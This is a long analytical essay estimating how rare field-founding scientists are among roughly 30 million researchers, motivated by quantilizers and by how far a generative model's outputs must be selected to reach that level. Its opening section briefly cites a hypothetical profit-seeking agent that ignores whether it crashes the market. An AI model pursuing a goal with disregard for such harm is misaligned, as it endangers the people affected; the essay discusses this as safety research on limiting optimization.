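# How rare history's most transformative scientists are among all researchers, and what it would take for a generative model to work at their level

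## The question and the terms it needs

Transformative scientists are those whom historians credit with founding a field or replacing the basic framework of an existing one. Lists of them range from a few dozen names to about a thousand, out of the tens of millions of people who have ever done research. If about 100 of 30 million researchers were transformative, that would be one in 300,000, and an AI model that imitated a researcher chosen at random each time would match a transformative one about once in 300,000 tries.

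That last step assumes that a model produces the same kinds of work as humans, at the same frequencies. This may well be wrong. Developers train language models on almost all the text they can get rather than on one person's, and they add tools and fast search, which is why *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats imitation as a possible way to exceed human ability. Evidence from current AI systems can test the assumption, but only once there is an estimate to compare that evidence with.

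### Why anyone asks

The question comes from AI safety. An agent that looks for the action with the highest score on some goal may choose one that its designers never thought to forbid. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a program built to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. It presents an alternative by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor, called a quantilizer. A quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of a trusted distribution of actions, such as actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them. This puts an upper limit on its expected harm.

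Developers already use a looser form of the idea. When they fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good outputs, they commonly penalize it for drifting from a "base policy", an earlier model that only predicts text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, call this penalty a reasonable attempt to avoid catastrophe, though most of their paper is about how it can fail. They also note that the penalty limits what the model can achieve, because it rules out the best-scoring policies.

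Imitating good people limits an agent more on some tasks than on others. According to *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an agent that draws a single output from a model of what good people would do is no more powerful than a random good person. It is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve quantum chemistry, because both outcomes are improbable under the distribution. Drawing more outputs and keeping the best one helps with the chemistry, but the more improbable the chosen output, the less we can trust it on the grounds that it came from a model of good people. A commenter on the essay wrote that the approach works when the training distribution is safe and "you don't need to filter very hard to succeed at the task".

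*when to use quantilization* reaches much the same condition through formal analysis. Quantilization suits tasks where it is enough to do better than a human demonstrator by some small factor. According to the paper, whether any important task is like that is still an open empirical question.

So it would help to know how far the hardest tasks lie from ordinary human behavior. Remaking a science is about as hard as intellectual work gets, and we can count the people who have done it. If one researcher in ten could do it, a system that stayed close to ordinary human behavior would manage it with little trouble, but it would be much less likely to succeed if the figure were one in 300,000.

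### Fractions and bits

Writers on this subject use *quantile* for the share of a population at or above a given level. A runner who finishes 50th in a field of 10,000 stands at the quantile 1 in 200. Written as a probability, that is p = 0.005, the chance that a random runner from the field did at least as well. (Statisticians usually mean something else by the word, namely the score at the cut-off, and they count from the bottom.)

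Very small fractions are hard to compare, so people often convert them into bits. Each bit of selection halves the pool. *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* explains this with the example of hiring. An employer who requires above-median mathematical skill rules out half the applicants, which is one bit. Requiring above-median writing as well brings the total to a little under two bits and leaves slightly more than a quarter of the applicants, because the two skills tend to go together. Requiring someone in the top 1/32 at writing alone takes five bits, because halving the pool five times leaves 1/32 of it.

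Reaching a level of rarity p takes log₂(1/p) bits. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposed this measure for any process that steers toward a goal, where p is the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of achieving the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so p is 1/4 and the answer is 2 bits.

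Ten halvings divide a pool by 1,024, so 1 in 1,000 is about 10 bits. Twenty halvings divide it by 1,048,576, so 1 in a million is about 20 bits. *How to measure optimisation power* gives the more precise figure of 19.9. Likewise, a player in a game of twenty questions can pick out one object from about a million if every question splits the remaining possibilities evenly.

| Rarity | Bits of selection | Example |
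|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | An above-median applicant |
| 1 in 32 | 5 | The best writer in a typical school class |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | The winner of a race with 1,000 runners |
| 1 in 30,000 | 14.9 | 1,000 transformative scientists among 30 million researchers |
| 1 in 300,000 | 18.2 | 100 among 30 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 30 among 30 million |
| 1 in 10 billion | 33.2 | The single best person in a pool somewhat larger than the world's population |

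Expressing rarity in bits turns multiplication into addition, so a tenfold error in either count moves the result by 3.3 bits, and going from a list of 1,000 transformative scientists to a list of 30 moves it by only 5. These small changes can make the estimate look more reliable than it is. A 5-bit change raises the number of tries, which cost money, from 30,000 to a million.

A number of bits also has meaning only for a specified pool. Yudkowsky gives the example of shuffling a book's letters at random. Getting a play as good as Shakespeare's that way would take far more than a trillion shuffles, and so far more than 40 bits. Plays of that quality are much less rare among those written by human playwrights. The number of bits needed to find a great scientific paper likewise depends on the pool.

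Bits also do not measure worth. *How to measure optimisation power* raises the possibility of a solution that is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. A scientist at 1 in a million is twice as many bits out as one at 1 in 1,000, but it does not follow that she is twice as good, or better by any other particular multiple.

### A model, its outputs and a judge

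A generative model is a system that learns to produce outputs with the frequencies in its training data. Suppose someone trains a program on a café's old order slips so that it can write new ones like them. If 30 percent of the real slips are for soup, about 30 percent of the program's slips will be too. Language models begin as generative models of text, but most then go through further training that changes the frequencies.

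Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, prefer the name "predictive model" because it draws attention to what the model predicts. They compare the collection of training data to a camera. The model learns about the world through what the camera records, and it cannot produce anything that could never have been recorded. At the café, a regular who always shouts her order across the counter leaves no slip, so the program cannot learn her habits. Likewise, a language model cannot learn from a scientist's discarded drafts unless somebody put them online.

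A model's base distribution is the set of outputs it gives, with their probabilities, before anyone selects among them or asks for something special. At the café, it might be soup at 30 percent, salad at 20 percent, and so on down to lobster at 1 in 1,000.

There are two ways to get more lobster out of the program without retraining it. One is conditioning, which means giving the model context that makes the desired output more probable. If somebody types "wedding anniversary" at the top of a blank slip and the program fills in the rest, the chance of lobster rises to, say, 1 in 125. With language models the context is usually a prompt, although Hubinger and colleagues also count some kinds of fine-tuning. In an example of theirs that is closer to research, the user shows the model a record of a researcher starting a project and has it produce the record from a year later. This kind of conditioning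 acts on what the record contains and only indirectly on the facts. Some customers write "anniversary" when they have none, hoping for a free dessert, and a good model of the slips will reproduce that pattern too.

The other way is selection, which means drawing many samples and keeping those that a test ranks highest. The café owner prints 1,000 slips and keeps the most expensive. The verifier is whatever judges the samples, and it can be a person, a program or another model. Here it is a price list, which makes no mistakes. If the owner wanted the most delicious lunch, somebody would have to taste all 1,000, and would probably stop being able to tell them apart well before the end. Deciding which of 1,000 papers will found a field is more like tasting the lunches than checking their prices.

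Measuring in bits lets us add the contributions of the two methods. Lobster starts about 10 bits away. The anniversary note raises its probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 125, a factor of eight, which is 3 bits. Selection has to supply the other 7 or so, so the owner now needs about 125 slips for each lobster instead of 1,000.

Each additional bit that selection has to supply doubles the number of samples needed, so k bits take about 2ᵏ samples. *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* argues that an employer who wants several independent skills in one person must test a number of applicants that grows exponentially with the number of skills, while the time needed to teach one person those skills grows only in proportion to their number. Something similar may be true of machines. As developers keep training a model toward better research, they shift its base distribution, so the rarity of good work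 among human researchers becomes a poor guide to its rarity among the model's outputs.

### The order of the estimate

The estimate starts with a list of the scientists who count as transformative. Such lists differ in length by a factor of about thirty, so the choice of list matters more than careful counting. The estimate also needs the number of researchers, meaning everyone who has done research, as shown by a publication, a degree or a job. These measures give different totals, so a total is of little use without its measure. The number of transformative scientists divided by the number of researchers is the raw quantile.

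The raw quantile then needs correcting, because it counts everyone without credit for a transformation as incapable of one. Some of them may have been as able as the credited scientists but had worse luck or entered a field at the wrong time. If there were ten such people for every name on the list, the ability would be roughly ten times as common as the credit.

The next step is to convert the estimate from people to model outputs. Counting researchers means counting whole careers, whereas one sample from a language model is closer to a page or a paper. Even transformative scientists write mostly ordinary papers, so decisive papers are a smaller fraction of all papers than their authors are of all authors. However, prolific authors and widely quoted work make up a disproportionate share of the training text. It is not obvious in advance which effect is larger.

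The last questions are how many of the required bits conditioning can provide, how many must then come from selection, and how much of the quantilizer's upper bound on harm remains after that much selection.

The figures in this example are invented. One hundred people among 30 million researchers is 1 in 300,000, or 18.2 bits. If there are nine equally able but unlucky researchers for each name on the list, people of that ability are 1 in 30,000, or 14.9 bits. If only one in a hundred of their papers is transformative, and all researchers write about the same number of papers, such a paper is 1 in 3 million, or 21.5 bits. A prompt that supplied 10 bits would leave 11.5 for selection, which would require about 3,000 samples for each success and a verifier able to recognize the right one.

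## Counting the scientists credited with transforming a field

The number of transformative scientists depends on how large a field someone must have founded or remade, and how thoroughly. It can range from near zero to thousands. Historians and philosophers have argued over the criteria for decades without agreeing on a list. Most existing lists come from people with other purposes, such as choosing a hundred biographies for a book.

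### What counts as a transformation

Much of the argument goes back to Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher who popularized the word "paradigm" in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* (2009) describes his model, in which a mature science repeatedly passes through the same stages.

In Kuhn's account, the cycle begins when a few solved problems become examples of how to do good research. A paradigm grows around them, a shared picture of what the field's part of the world is like and which questions are worth asking. Researchers then spend most of their time on what Kuhn called normal science, working on puzzles that the paradigm all but guarantees they can solve. They do not look for big surprises, but this detailed work also turns up results that do not fit the paradigm. If the best people in the field keep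 failing to explain these results, researchers lose confidence in the paradigm and a crisis begins, in which they will consider serious alternatives. A revolution happens when one alternative wins over a leading group. Kuhn thought the change ran so deep that the two sides no longer shared standards for comparing their theories, or even the meanings of their words. He insisted, for example, that "mass" in Einstein's physics does not mean what it meant in Newton's.

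Almost nobody who studies science professionally accepts Kuhn's model in every detail, and philosophers still dispute whether any revolution fits it strictly. Stephen Toulmin and June Goodfield, writing about Copernicus the year before Kuhn's book came out, thought that in science "thorough-going revolutions are just about out of the question". In a more recent history textbook, Peter Bowler and Iwan Morus ask of practically every major development whether it was a revolution by Kuhn's standards.

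Other episodes transformed a science without following Kuhn's stages. Before about 1930, analytical chemists mainly separated substances from one another. Their successors use large, expensive instruments to measure physical properties. No crisis preceded this change, since the old methods worked and the new ones worked better. Molecular biology grew from a small group's specialty into something children learn at primary school in less than two decades, without overturning Darwin's framework.

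The historian I. B. Cohen proposed four tests for a scientific revolution: the scientists involved must see themselves as revolutionaries and their contemporaries must agree, documentary histories must count the episode as a revolution, later historians and philosophers must concur, and so must later scientists in the field. Copernicus, whose book on the revolutions of the heavens helped give us the word "revolution", fails because he was a conservative and few people paid attention to his work for half a century. Max Planck, whose radiation law of 1900 became a pillar of quantum theory, is a doubtful case. Kuhn concluded that Planck had not thought of himself as a revolutionary, and moved the start of the quantum revolution to the work of Einstein and Paul Ehrenfest in 1905. The philosopher Davis Baird argues that analytical chemistry passes all four tests.

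Kuhn's later views, by contrast, would raise the count. He came to think that most revolutions resemble the splitting of a biological species. A group of researchers develops concepts that no longer match those of its neighbors, founds its own journals and conferences, and leaves the rest of the field much as it was. Even in 1962 he had allowed that a tiny subspecialty could have a revolution that looked like steady progress to outsiders. If every such split counts, and each has at least one founder, transformative scientists could number in the thousands. Kuhn's criterion is therefore a poor tool for counting, because a strict reading may admit nobody while a loose one admits the founder of every specialty with its own journal.

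The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, who has spent decades studying scientific genius, looks at the contribution instead of the community. Creative scientists have ideas that are original and useful. A genius, in his definition, has ideas that are also surprising, in that they go beyond anything the existing expertise in the field would lead to. He finds that geniuses have mattered to science in two main ways. Some founded a discipline, as Galileo did with telescopic astronomy. Others overturned one, as Darwin did when many biologists believed that species had been fixed since the Creation. (Simonton also suspects that neither is possible any longer in the natural sciences.)

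This test is easier to apply to a person than Kuhn's because it does not require a crisis or a breakdown in communication, or depend on whether Copernicus felt like a rebel. It is also demanding. Simonton compares many modern Nobel laureates to Olympic champions who beat the record by a fraction of a second. These laureates improve the precision or reach of a theory, which is a great achievement but does not transform the discipline. No full list exists of the people who pass the test, so for numbers we have to use lists that other people made by other rules, and judge how closely each one fits.

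### From ten theories to four thousand names

The strictest lists name theories first, then the people credited with them. Science News' *Top 10 revolutionary scientific theories*, by the magazine's former editor Tom Siegfried, starts with Copernicus's sun-centered system and evolution by natural selection and ends with information theory. Siegfried looks for a new framework that solves problems the old one could not, a criterion close to Kuhn's. He lists 19 names for the ten theories, including seven for quantum theory. Einstein appears under three theories.

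Siegfried applies his own criterion loosely. He admits that information theory had no real predecessor to overthrow, that game theory did not quite revolutionize economics, and that special relativity kept a good deal of classical physics. Information theory would still qualify under Simonton's test because it founded a discipline. The list might shrink to six or seven theories under a stricter standard, or grow under a more generous one, which would start by adding Newton's work.

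Newton does come first in another ranking, in the political scientist Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment* (2003). Murray scored eminent people from 1 to 100 within each field by how much attention reference works give them. In his inventories for the sciences, medicine and technology, 14 people score above 90. They include Galileo and Kepler in astronomy, Darwin and Aristotle in biology, and Newton and Einstein in physics, but also Edison and Watt, whom most people would call inventors.

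Siegfried's 19 scientists and Murray's 14 share just three names: Einstein, Darwin and Lavoisier. Copernicus is first on Siegfried's list but only fifth among Murray's astronomers. Together, the lists name 30 people. Their similar lengths are weak evidence that there are about 15 or 20 scientists of this rank, because both lengths follow from a choice. Siegfried wanted ten theories, and the cut-off of 90 for Murray's list is a round number.

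The many books about the hundred greatest scientists don't establish how many scientists transformed a field, because publishers choose the number. They like 100 but settle for fewer when space is short, and one illustrated history of the greatest scientists has 43 biographies. The books do show which names authors add after Newton, Darwin and Einstein, such as Boyle, Maxwell, Mendeleev and Pasteur. Most of these additions have a fair claim to have founded or remade a discipline, though usually a smaller one than physics or biology.

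Such authors choose different people, so merging their books gives many more than a hundred names. A 2024 dataset of major discoveries combined seven of these books with the list of Nobel Prizes. It includes all 533 discoveries that won a Nobel Prize in science or economics between 1901 and 2022, plus the 228 discoveries in the books, after removing duplicates, that had not won one. In total, it covers 761 discoveries by 982 people.

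About 100 of the 228 date from the same period as the prizes, leaving only about 128 from all of science before then, so five-sixths of the dataset comes from the age of the Nobel Prize. Science did grow enormously in that time. But a prize committee that meets every year has to choose a winner even when nobody has recently transformed a field, which must lower the standard. Donna Strickland and Gérard Mourou, for example, won for a way of making very short, intense laser pulses. Surgeons now use such pulses, but the method did not replace the framework of optics. The 982 are best read as major discoverers, only some of whom transformed a field.

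Murray's full inventory is larger still, at 4,002 "significant figures" between 800 BC and 1950. (*Pantheon 1.0, a manually verified dataset of globally famous biographies* (2015) gives the total as 3,869, a difference too small to matter here.) This total should not be used as a numerator, since it includes Beethoven, Shakespeare and many painters. Mike Luciuk, in *The Greatest Historical Astronomers*, gives the size of five of the science inventories: 124 astronomers, 204 chemists, 85 earth scientists, 218 physicists and 101 mathematicians, or 732 in all. Adding biology, medicine and technology would bring the total to about 1,170 if those three are of average size. A few people appear twice, as Newton does under physics and mathematics, so the number of individuals is somewhat lower. It cannot exceed 2,352, because 1,650 of the 4,002 are writers and musicians.

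Murray also counted the events mentioned in his sources. Of the 8,759 he found, he classes 1,560 as significant and 369 as the most important. These figures do not give a count of people directly, because several scientists can share credit for one event and the same scientist can be credited with several. They do suggest that a list of the scientists behind the central advances would run to a few hundred names.

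### How reference books become a score

Murray's method belongs to historiometry, a field dating back to the nineteenth century that uses written records to study eminent people statistically. Its premise, according to The Atlas Society's *Charles Murray's Human Accomplishment*, is that experts give more space to more eminent people and more important achievements.

For each field, Murray collected the leading histories and biographical dictionaries and kept those that covered it comprehensively. To limit national favoritism, he tried to give weight to sources from outside a person's own country. For Western art he used 14 sources, and for every name in each index he recorded measures such as the number of pages that mention the artist. He counted anyone who appears in at least half of the qualified sources as a significant figure. Each figure's raw score is their share of the sources' total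 coverage of significant figures in the field, which he rescaled linearly to a range of 1 to 100.

Scores are not comparable across fields, so a 90 in Indian literature, which has 43 significant figures, does not mean the same as a 90 in Western literature, which has 835. Small differences within a field also mean little. The logician Harvey Friedman posted some of the mathematicians' scores to a mailing list as New Year's entertainment. He remarked that some of the numbers "look ridiculous, as to be expected", and that they purport to show what history currently values (Friedman, 2003, *Interesting book*).

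The count depends more on the 50 percent rule than on the scores, and Murray concedes that the percentage is arbitrary. The scores follow a Lotka curve, in which the number of people with score x is roughly C/xⁿ, where C and n depend on the field. If n were 2, people with ten times a given score would be a hundred times rarer. The curve falls smoothly, with no gap between the transformative scientists and the merely important ones, so the size of the transformative group depends on where somebody draws the line.

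The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that the sizes of scientific revolutions follow a power law, as those of earthquakes do, with perhaps ten changes of one magnitude for every change of the next magnitude up. Nobody has measured this well, because it is hard to say how large a revolution was. If it is right, though, the number of revolutions depends on how small a change we agree to count.

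### Whether the scores can be trusted

Defenders of historiometry point out that different measures of eminence agree. A friendly review of Murray's book in The American Conservative says that social scientists from Francis Galton onward have repeatedly validated such measures over decades of use. The Pantheon project provides a more specific test. It covers people with biographies in more than 25 language editions of Wikipedia, and measures their fame by the number of languages and by an index of historical popularity. *Pantheon 1.0, a manually verified dataset of globally famous biographies* reports that these measures match well with Murray's data and with the records of Formula One drivers, tennis players, swimmers and chess players.

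The sporting comparisons are better evidence than the agreement with Murray. Race results do not depend on what anybody wrote in an encyclopedia, so if the fastest drivers also have the most Wikipedia pages, fame must reflect real achievement. Unfortunately, science has no equivalent of race results. The agreement with Murray is weaker evidence because Wikipedia's writers consult much the same histories and biographical dictionaries that he did.

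Copying may also be a problem in Murray's data. If he had used ten histories of a field, and six had taken their names from the same old encyclopedia, a minor figure in that encyclopedia would pass the 50 percent test because of one editor's opinion, and the ten books would look like a consensus. It is unclear how often this happens, but historians do read one another, and textbook authors read historians.

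In the 1920s the psychologist Catharine Cox estimated the intelligence of about 300 famous people from their biographies, and her estimates appeared to correlate with their eminence. Simonton, who was Murray's mentor and does not oppose the method, concluded in *Abstracts 1-199* that the correlation was an artifact, caused partly by differences in the reliability of the data and especially by a bias in how her sample covered different periods. Eminence scores can therefore be consistent with one another without measuring ability.

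A correlation between two rankings measures how similarly they order people, but it doesn't provide a cutoff for whom to count. Even if every historian agreed on the ranking of the first 5,000 scientists, we would still have to choose whether to count the top 10, 100 or 1,000.

### Who is missing

Some of the errors in these lists have a known direction, and the best documented come from language. For one study, Simonton used works in European languages to compile a list of more than 10,000 notable people from Chinese civilization. One of his graduate students, who could use Chinese reference works, later counted only literary creators and found almost three times as many as Simonton had. The shortfall for Chinese scientists might be smaller or larger than for writers, but it is hard to believe there is none.

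How often books mention even the most famous scientists depends on the language. *Long live the scientists* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) compares mentions of Newton and Einstein. Newton has led in British English for the past hundred years, but Einstein overtook him in American English and in German in the second half of the twentieth century. This does not affect a count, since any reasonably long list would include both men. A Russian or Korean chemist near the cut-off could more easily be left out, and Wang and colleagues note that books in those languages are badly underrepresented in Google's collection. Murray found only 11 significant scientific figures in the Soviet Union between 1920 and 1950, against 105 in the United States. He blames totalitarian rule, which may be most of the explanation, but a gap in the sources would produce the same pattern.

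Women make up 5 percent of the people behind the 761 major discoveries and 2.2 percent of Murray's significant figures. These shares are low partly because universities and academies kept women out of science for most of history. That exclusion leaves the fraction of transformative scientists about the same, because women who never got to do research are missing from both the list and the total number of researchers. Other women did the research but did not get the credit. They are missing only from the list, which makes transformative scientists look rarer than they were. Rosalind Franklin, whose X-ray work was essential to finding the structure of DNA, is the standard example.

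Franklin is also an example of how only a few of the people behind a discovery get credit. The Nobel Prize allows at most three winners per field each year, and the average prize-winning discovery has 1.4 laureates. When Max Perutz shared the 1962 chemistry prize for work on protein structure, he credited 21 other researchers in his speech. Finding the Higgs boson took hundreds of people. Counting everyone whose contribution was essential would make the lists several times longer and make it harder to say what any one person had done.

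Recent work is missing because recognition takes time. Nobel Prizes come an average of 21 years after the discovery they honor, or 31 years in economics. In 1912 Alfred Wegener proposed that continents drift, but geologists didn't assemble the theory of plate tectonics until the 1960s. Only 125 of the 761 major discoveries date from 1975 or later. Such discoveries may have become rarer, or historians may not have noticed the latest ones yet; we can't tell which from the lists. Murray avoided the opposite error, favoring work that is fresh in memory, by stopping at 1950.

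Nearly all of these omissions make the lists too short, while annual prizes and books with a hundred places to fill make them too long. I would not correct for each of these separately. Even if the omissions outweighed the padding and the true number were three times what a list suggests, the result would change by only 1.6 bits, about half the step between one working number below and the next.

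### Three working numbers

About 10 people changed the framework of an entire major science, such as physics, chemistry or biology. Newton, Lavoisier, Darwin and Einstein are the clearest cases. The lists at this level have 14 and 19 names, but both include people who do not quite belong. Roughly 10 would still qualify under a strict reading of either Kuhn or Simonton, so 10 is the right numerator for estimating how rare scientists like Darwin are.

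About 100 people, such as Maxwell, Mendeleev and Pasteur, founded or remade a discipline that a general history of science would treat as one of its main subjects. This count comes closest to Simonton's test, and so to the usual meaning of a transformative scientist. It is also the least certain of the three, partly because it was influenced by the popularity of books with 100 in the title. The only independent support is rough. The dataset of major discoveries has about 128 from before the Nobel era, and Murray's 369 most important events would put the figure somewhat higher. The evidence doesn't rule out 200 or 300.

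About 1,000 people are credited with a major discovery of any kind. A count based on prizes and textbooks gives 982, and Murray's count, based on page space in reference works, gives roughly 1,170. The agreement is partly luck, since Murray's count includes engineers and stops in 1950, while the other runs to 2022 and takes most of its names from the Nobel Prize. Many of these people improved a framework that somebody else had built, so 1,000 is a generous upper figure for scientists whom historians already credit with transforming a field. Murray's figure should be compared only with the number of researchers up to 1950.

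## Counting everyone who has done research

About 30 million people have done research, counting everyone who has spent part of their working life on it. The true figure could be anywhere from 10 million to 100 million, depending mostly on how we define a researcher. Nobody keeps a register of researchers, so the estimate relies on records of jobs, degrees and publications kept for other purposes.

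These records disagree partly because they cover different periods. An employment survey counts the people working in a single year. A database of authors may go back a century, but it is often unclear how many people the names belong to.

### People employed to do research

The standard employment figures come from the UNESCO Institute for Statistics, which relies on national surveys of research and development (R&D). According to Our World in Data's *Number of R&D researchers per million people*, UNESCO defines researchers as professionals who create new knowledge, products, processes or methods, or who manage such work. This includes engineers who develop products, humanities scholars, and master's and doctoral students who do R&D. Technicians and support staff are counted only in the wider category of R&D personnel.

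The figures are full-time equivalents, so a lecturer who spends half her hours on research counts as half a researcher.

The United Nations' *SG Progress Report 2026* (2026) gives the latest global rate, 1,486 researchers per million inhabitants in 2023, up from 1,141 in 2015. Multiplying these rates by the world's population gives about 8.5 million researchers in 2015 and 12 million in 2023. The number of researchers grew by 4.4 percent a year, mainly because of growth in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia.

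Older totals still circulate, sometimes with errors. UNESCO's figure for 2018 was 8.854 million researchers, which The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, misprinted as "8,854 million". The newer series implies well over 9 million for 2018, so UNESCO has probably revised the earlier years upward.

Ayan, Haak and Ginther (2021), in *How many researchers are there in the world?*, argue that surveys of employers miss many people who do research. UNESCO, for instance, extrapolates its figure for the United States from data about 20 years old. Their paper instead uses an American survey that asks college graduates about their own jobs. In 2017, 3.4 million graduates gave R&D as their main activity at work and 6.1 million gave it as their second. Another 11.3 million spent at least a tenth of their time on it. Ayan and colleagues weighted each group by its likely hours, so that someone in a full-time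 job with R&D as a second activity counted as a quarter of a researcher. This gave 5.65 million full-time equivalents, 2.6 times UNESCO's figure for all American R&D staff.

They also extended the American pattern to the rest of the world, adjusting for how many people in each country have degrees. This gave about 35 million people with R&D as their main activity, and 97 million once they added those with R&D as their second. They call this a thought experiment, and the larger number certainly includes people whom few would call researchers. Even among Americans with R&D as their main activity, over half had no degree beyond a bachelor's. Writers, editors, journalists and historians made up 6.8 percent, and some of them may have counted research for magazine articles as R&D.

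Counting people in scientific occupations would not be enough to establish how many people have done research. Many people in science and technology jobs do no R&D, and some of those who work on R&D have other kinds of jobs (OECD, 2026).

### Names on papers

Author databases cover past researchers as well as present ones. The best-known count comes from *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce* (Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans, 2014), which used Elsevier's Scopus database. Scopus gives each author a separate identifier. Between 1996 and 2011, 15,153,100 identifiers had at least one publication, but only 150,608 had at least one in every year.

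That persistent 1 percent contributed to 42 percent of all papers and 87 percent of those with more than 1,000 citations. Fifty-eight percent of all identifiers have publications in only one year, and the median author outside the persistent group has a single item. Ioannidis and colleagues suggest that many of these less frequent authors were trainees or support staff, and that others worked in hospitals or companies, where publishing matters less.

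The number of researchers in one database can change a hundredfold depending on how often a person has to publish to be counted. Researchers who publish steadily would make a poor denominator, because steady publication is already a sign of success, and the estimate is supposed to measure how rare success is. Counting only them would also exclude some of the people on the lists, such as Gregor Mendel, who founded genetics largely with one paper on peas.

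The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, objected that Scopus identifiers don't always correspond to individual people. Scopus sometimes splits one author's work among several identifiers. Paul Albert of Weill Cornell Medical College found this fault in over 700 of the more than 1,000 records he sampled. Some identifiers also belong to research groups. The blog compared the 15 million identifiers with a World Bank figure of 8.9 million people in R&D, and called the paper's own check of 20 records feeble.

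Ioannidis and colleagues checked 20 records from the persistent group, which all belonged to real individuals, and another 20 from outside it. Of the second 20, 13 clearly belonged to people with no other identifier, two were parts of a split record, and five had names too common to settle. This suggests that splitting inflates the total somewhat, but 20 records are too few to show by how much. The World Bank comparison is weaker than it looks, because 8.9 million is the number of people at work at one time, while the 15 million appeared over 16 years.

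Kwiek and Szymula (2023), in *Young male and female scientists*, count only 4.3 million scientists for 1990–2021, also from Scopus. Their number is much smaller because they were studying gender and age, and so kept only authors with at least three papers, in science, engineering or medicine, whose gender they could infer from their names and who worked in one of 38 mostly rich countries, not including China, India, Brazil or Russia. The Scopus totals they started from are more useful here. Up to 2021, Scopus had 36.4 million authors of journal articles and conference papers, of whom 12.1 million had at least three. Many of the records with only one or two papers belong to real people, but Kwiek and Szymula note that these small records are also more likely to be mistakes by the software that matches names.

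Newer counts are higher. In *How a Changing Geography of Research can accelerate the Advancement*, Brito Cruz (2025) reports 7.5 million authors of research articles in Scopus for 2024 alone and 18.9 million for 2021 through 2024. The four-year total is much larger because many authors did not publish every year. Scopus covers work in English better than work in other languages, so these totals leave out some researchers who don't publish in English.

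The largest count comes from OpenAlex, a free catalog of scholarly work. OpenAlex's *Authors Overview* lists 103,200,141 authors, but elsewhere on the same page it gives the number as "over 120 million". The smaller figure may leave out profiles that editors have emptied. OpenAlex counts anyone credited on a scholarly document as an author, and it uses software to work out which documents credited to a name like "J. Smith" belong to the same person. Only about one profile in ten has an ORCID, a personal identifier that researchers can register.

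This software also makes the opposite mistake and merges different people. Augustyn (2026), in *Significant errors in author information*, complained that the profile of a specialist in metal alloys had the ORCID of someone who studies proteins. Another user replied that his doctoral adviser, Dan Schwartz, shared a profile with someone else of the same name. Merging makes the count too low and splitting makes it too high, and it is hard to tell from examples which happens more often.

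*A Century of Science* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2017) counted 53.3 million authors in the Microsoft Academic Graph from 1900 to 2015, excluding those not linked to the main network through co-authors. Between 40 and 50 percent of new authors never published again after their first year. Careers, measured from first paper to last, averaged about ten years in the first half of the twentieth century and have since become shorter, although authors who started recently have not had time for long careers.

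| Source | Who counts as an author | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ioannidis and colleagues | Published every year, 1996–2011 | 0.15 million |
| Kwiek and Szymula | Three or more papers, 38 countries, science and medicine, 1990–2021 | 4.3 million |
| Brito Cruz | Published an article in 2024 | 7.5 million |
| Kwiek and Szymula | Three or more papers, up to 2021 | 12.1 million |
| Ioannidis and colleagues | Published at least once, 1996–2011 | 15.2 million |
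| Brito Cruz | Published an article, 2021–2024 | 18.9 million |
| Kwiek and Szymula | One or more papers, up to 2021 | 36.4 million |
| Dong and colleagues | One or more publications, 1900–2015 | 53.3 million |
| OpenAlex | Credited on any scholarly document | 103.2 million |

### How many are still alive

Employment figures avoid the trouble with names, but past researchers have to be added to them. Derek de Solla Price, a founder of the statistical study of science, made the well-known claim in *Science Since Babylon* (1961) that 80 to 90 percent of all the scientists who had ever lived were alive at the time, which suggests that there are not many to add.

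This follows from steady growth. Price thought that the number of scientists doubled about every 15 years. If so, half of all scientists in history started in the past 15 years, three-quarters in the past 30, and seven-eighths in the past 45. Price's range is therefore what we would expect if scientists live for 35 to 50 years after they start.

In *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today*, Gastfriend checked whether the claim still held half a century later. He gathered the number of doctorates awarded each year in the United States, Britain, Australia, India and China, and found that the total had doubled about every 18 years since 1961. He assumed that people earn a doctorate at 27 and die at 80, so everyone who earned one in 1959 or later would still have been alive in 2012. They made up 90 percent of everyone who had earned one since 1900.

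The data have large gaps. Records for most of the five countries began only in 1999, so Gastfriend drew a straight line back to the year of the first doctorate. He had no figures for Germany, which awarded many doctorates before the Second World War and would have increased the count of researchers who have died. The share still alive is probably a little below 90 percent. The growth rate is better supported. Doubling every 18 years means growth of about 3.9 percent a year, which falls between the rates in two UNESCO series. The current series gives 4.4 percent. For an older one, UN News' *UNESCO report highlights need for greater investment, diversity in science* reports a rise of 13.7 percent between 2014 and 2018, or about 3.3 percent a year.

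Doctorates are better for measuring growth than for counting researchers. Neither Faraday nor Darwin earned one. In the American surveys that Ayan and colleagues used, 3.4 million college graduates had R&D as their main activity, but only about 364,000 of them had doctorates, so counting doctorates alone would miss roughly nine in ten.

### From the present workforce to a total

Price's percentage covers all living people who have done research, including those who have stopped, whereas UNESCO counts only those doing research now. To get from UNESCO's figure to everyone who has ever done research, we need to know how long people stay in research.

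Suppose that the number of people entering research grows at a steady rate g, and that E people enter this year. Then E·e^(−gt) people entered t years ago, and adding up all past years gives E/g people in total. If everybody stays for L years, those still working are the ones who entered within the last L years. Adding up only those years gives (E/g)·(1 − e^(−gL)). Dividing one sum by the other gives

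everyone ever = current workforce / (1 − e^(−gL))

Doubling every 18 years means g is 0.0385. With the 8.5 million researchers of 2015 and careers of 30 years, the bracket is 0.68 and the total is about 12 million. With careers of 10 years, the bracket falls to 0.32 and the total rises to about 27 million, because more people have passed through the same number of jobs.

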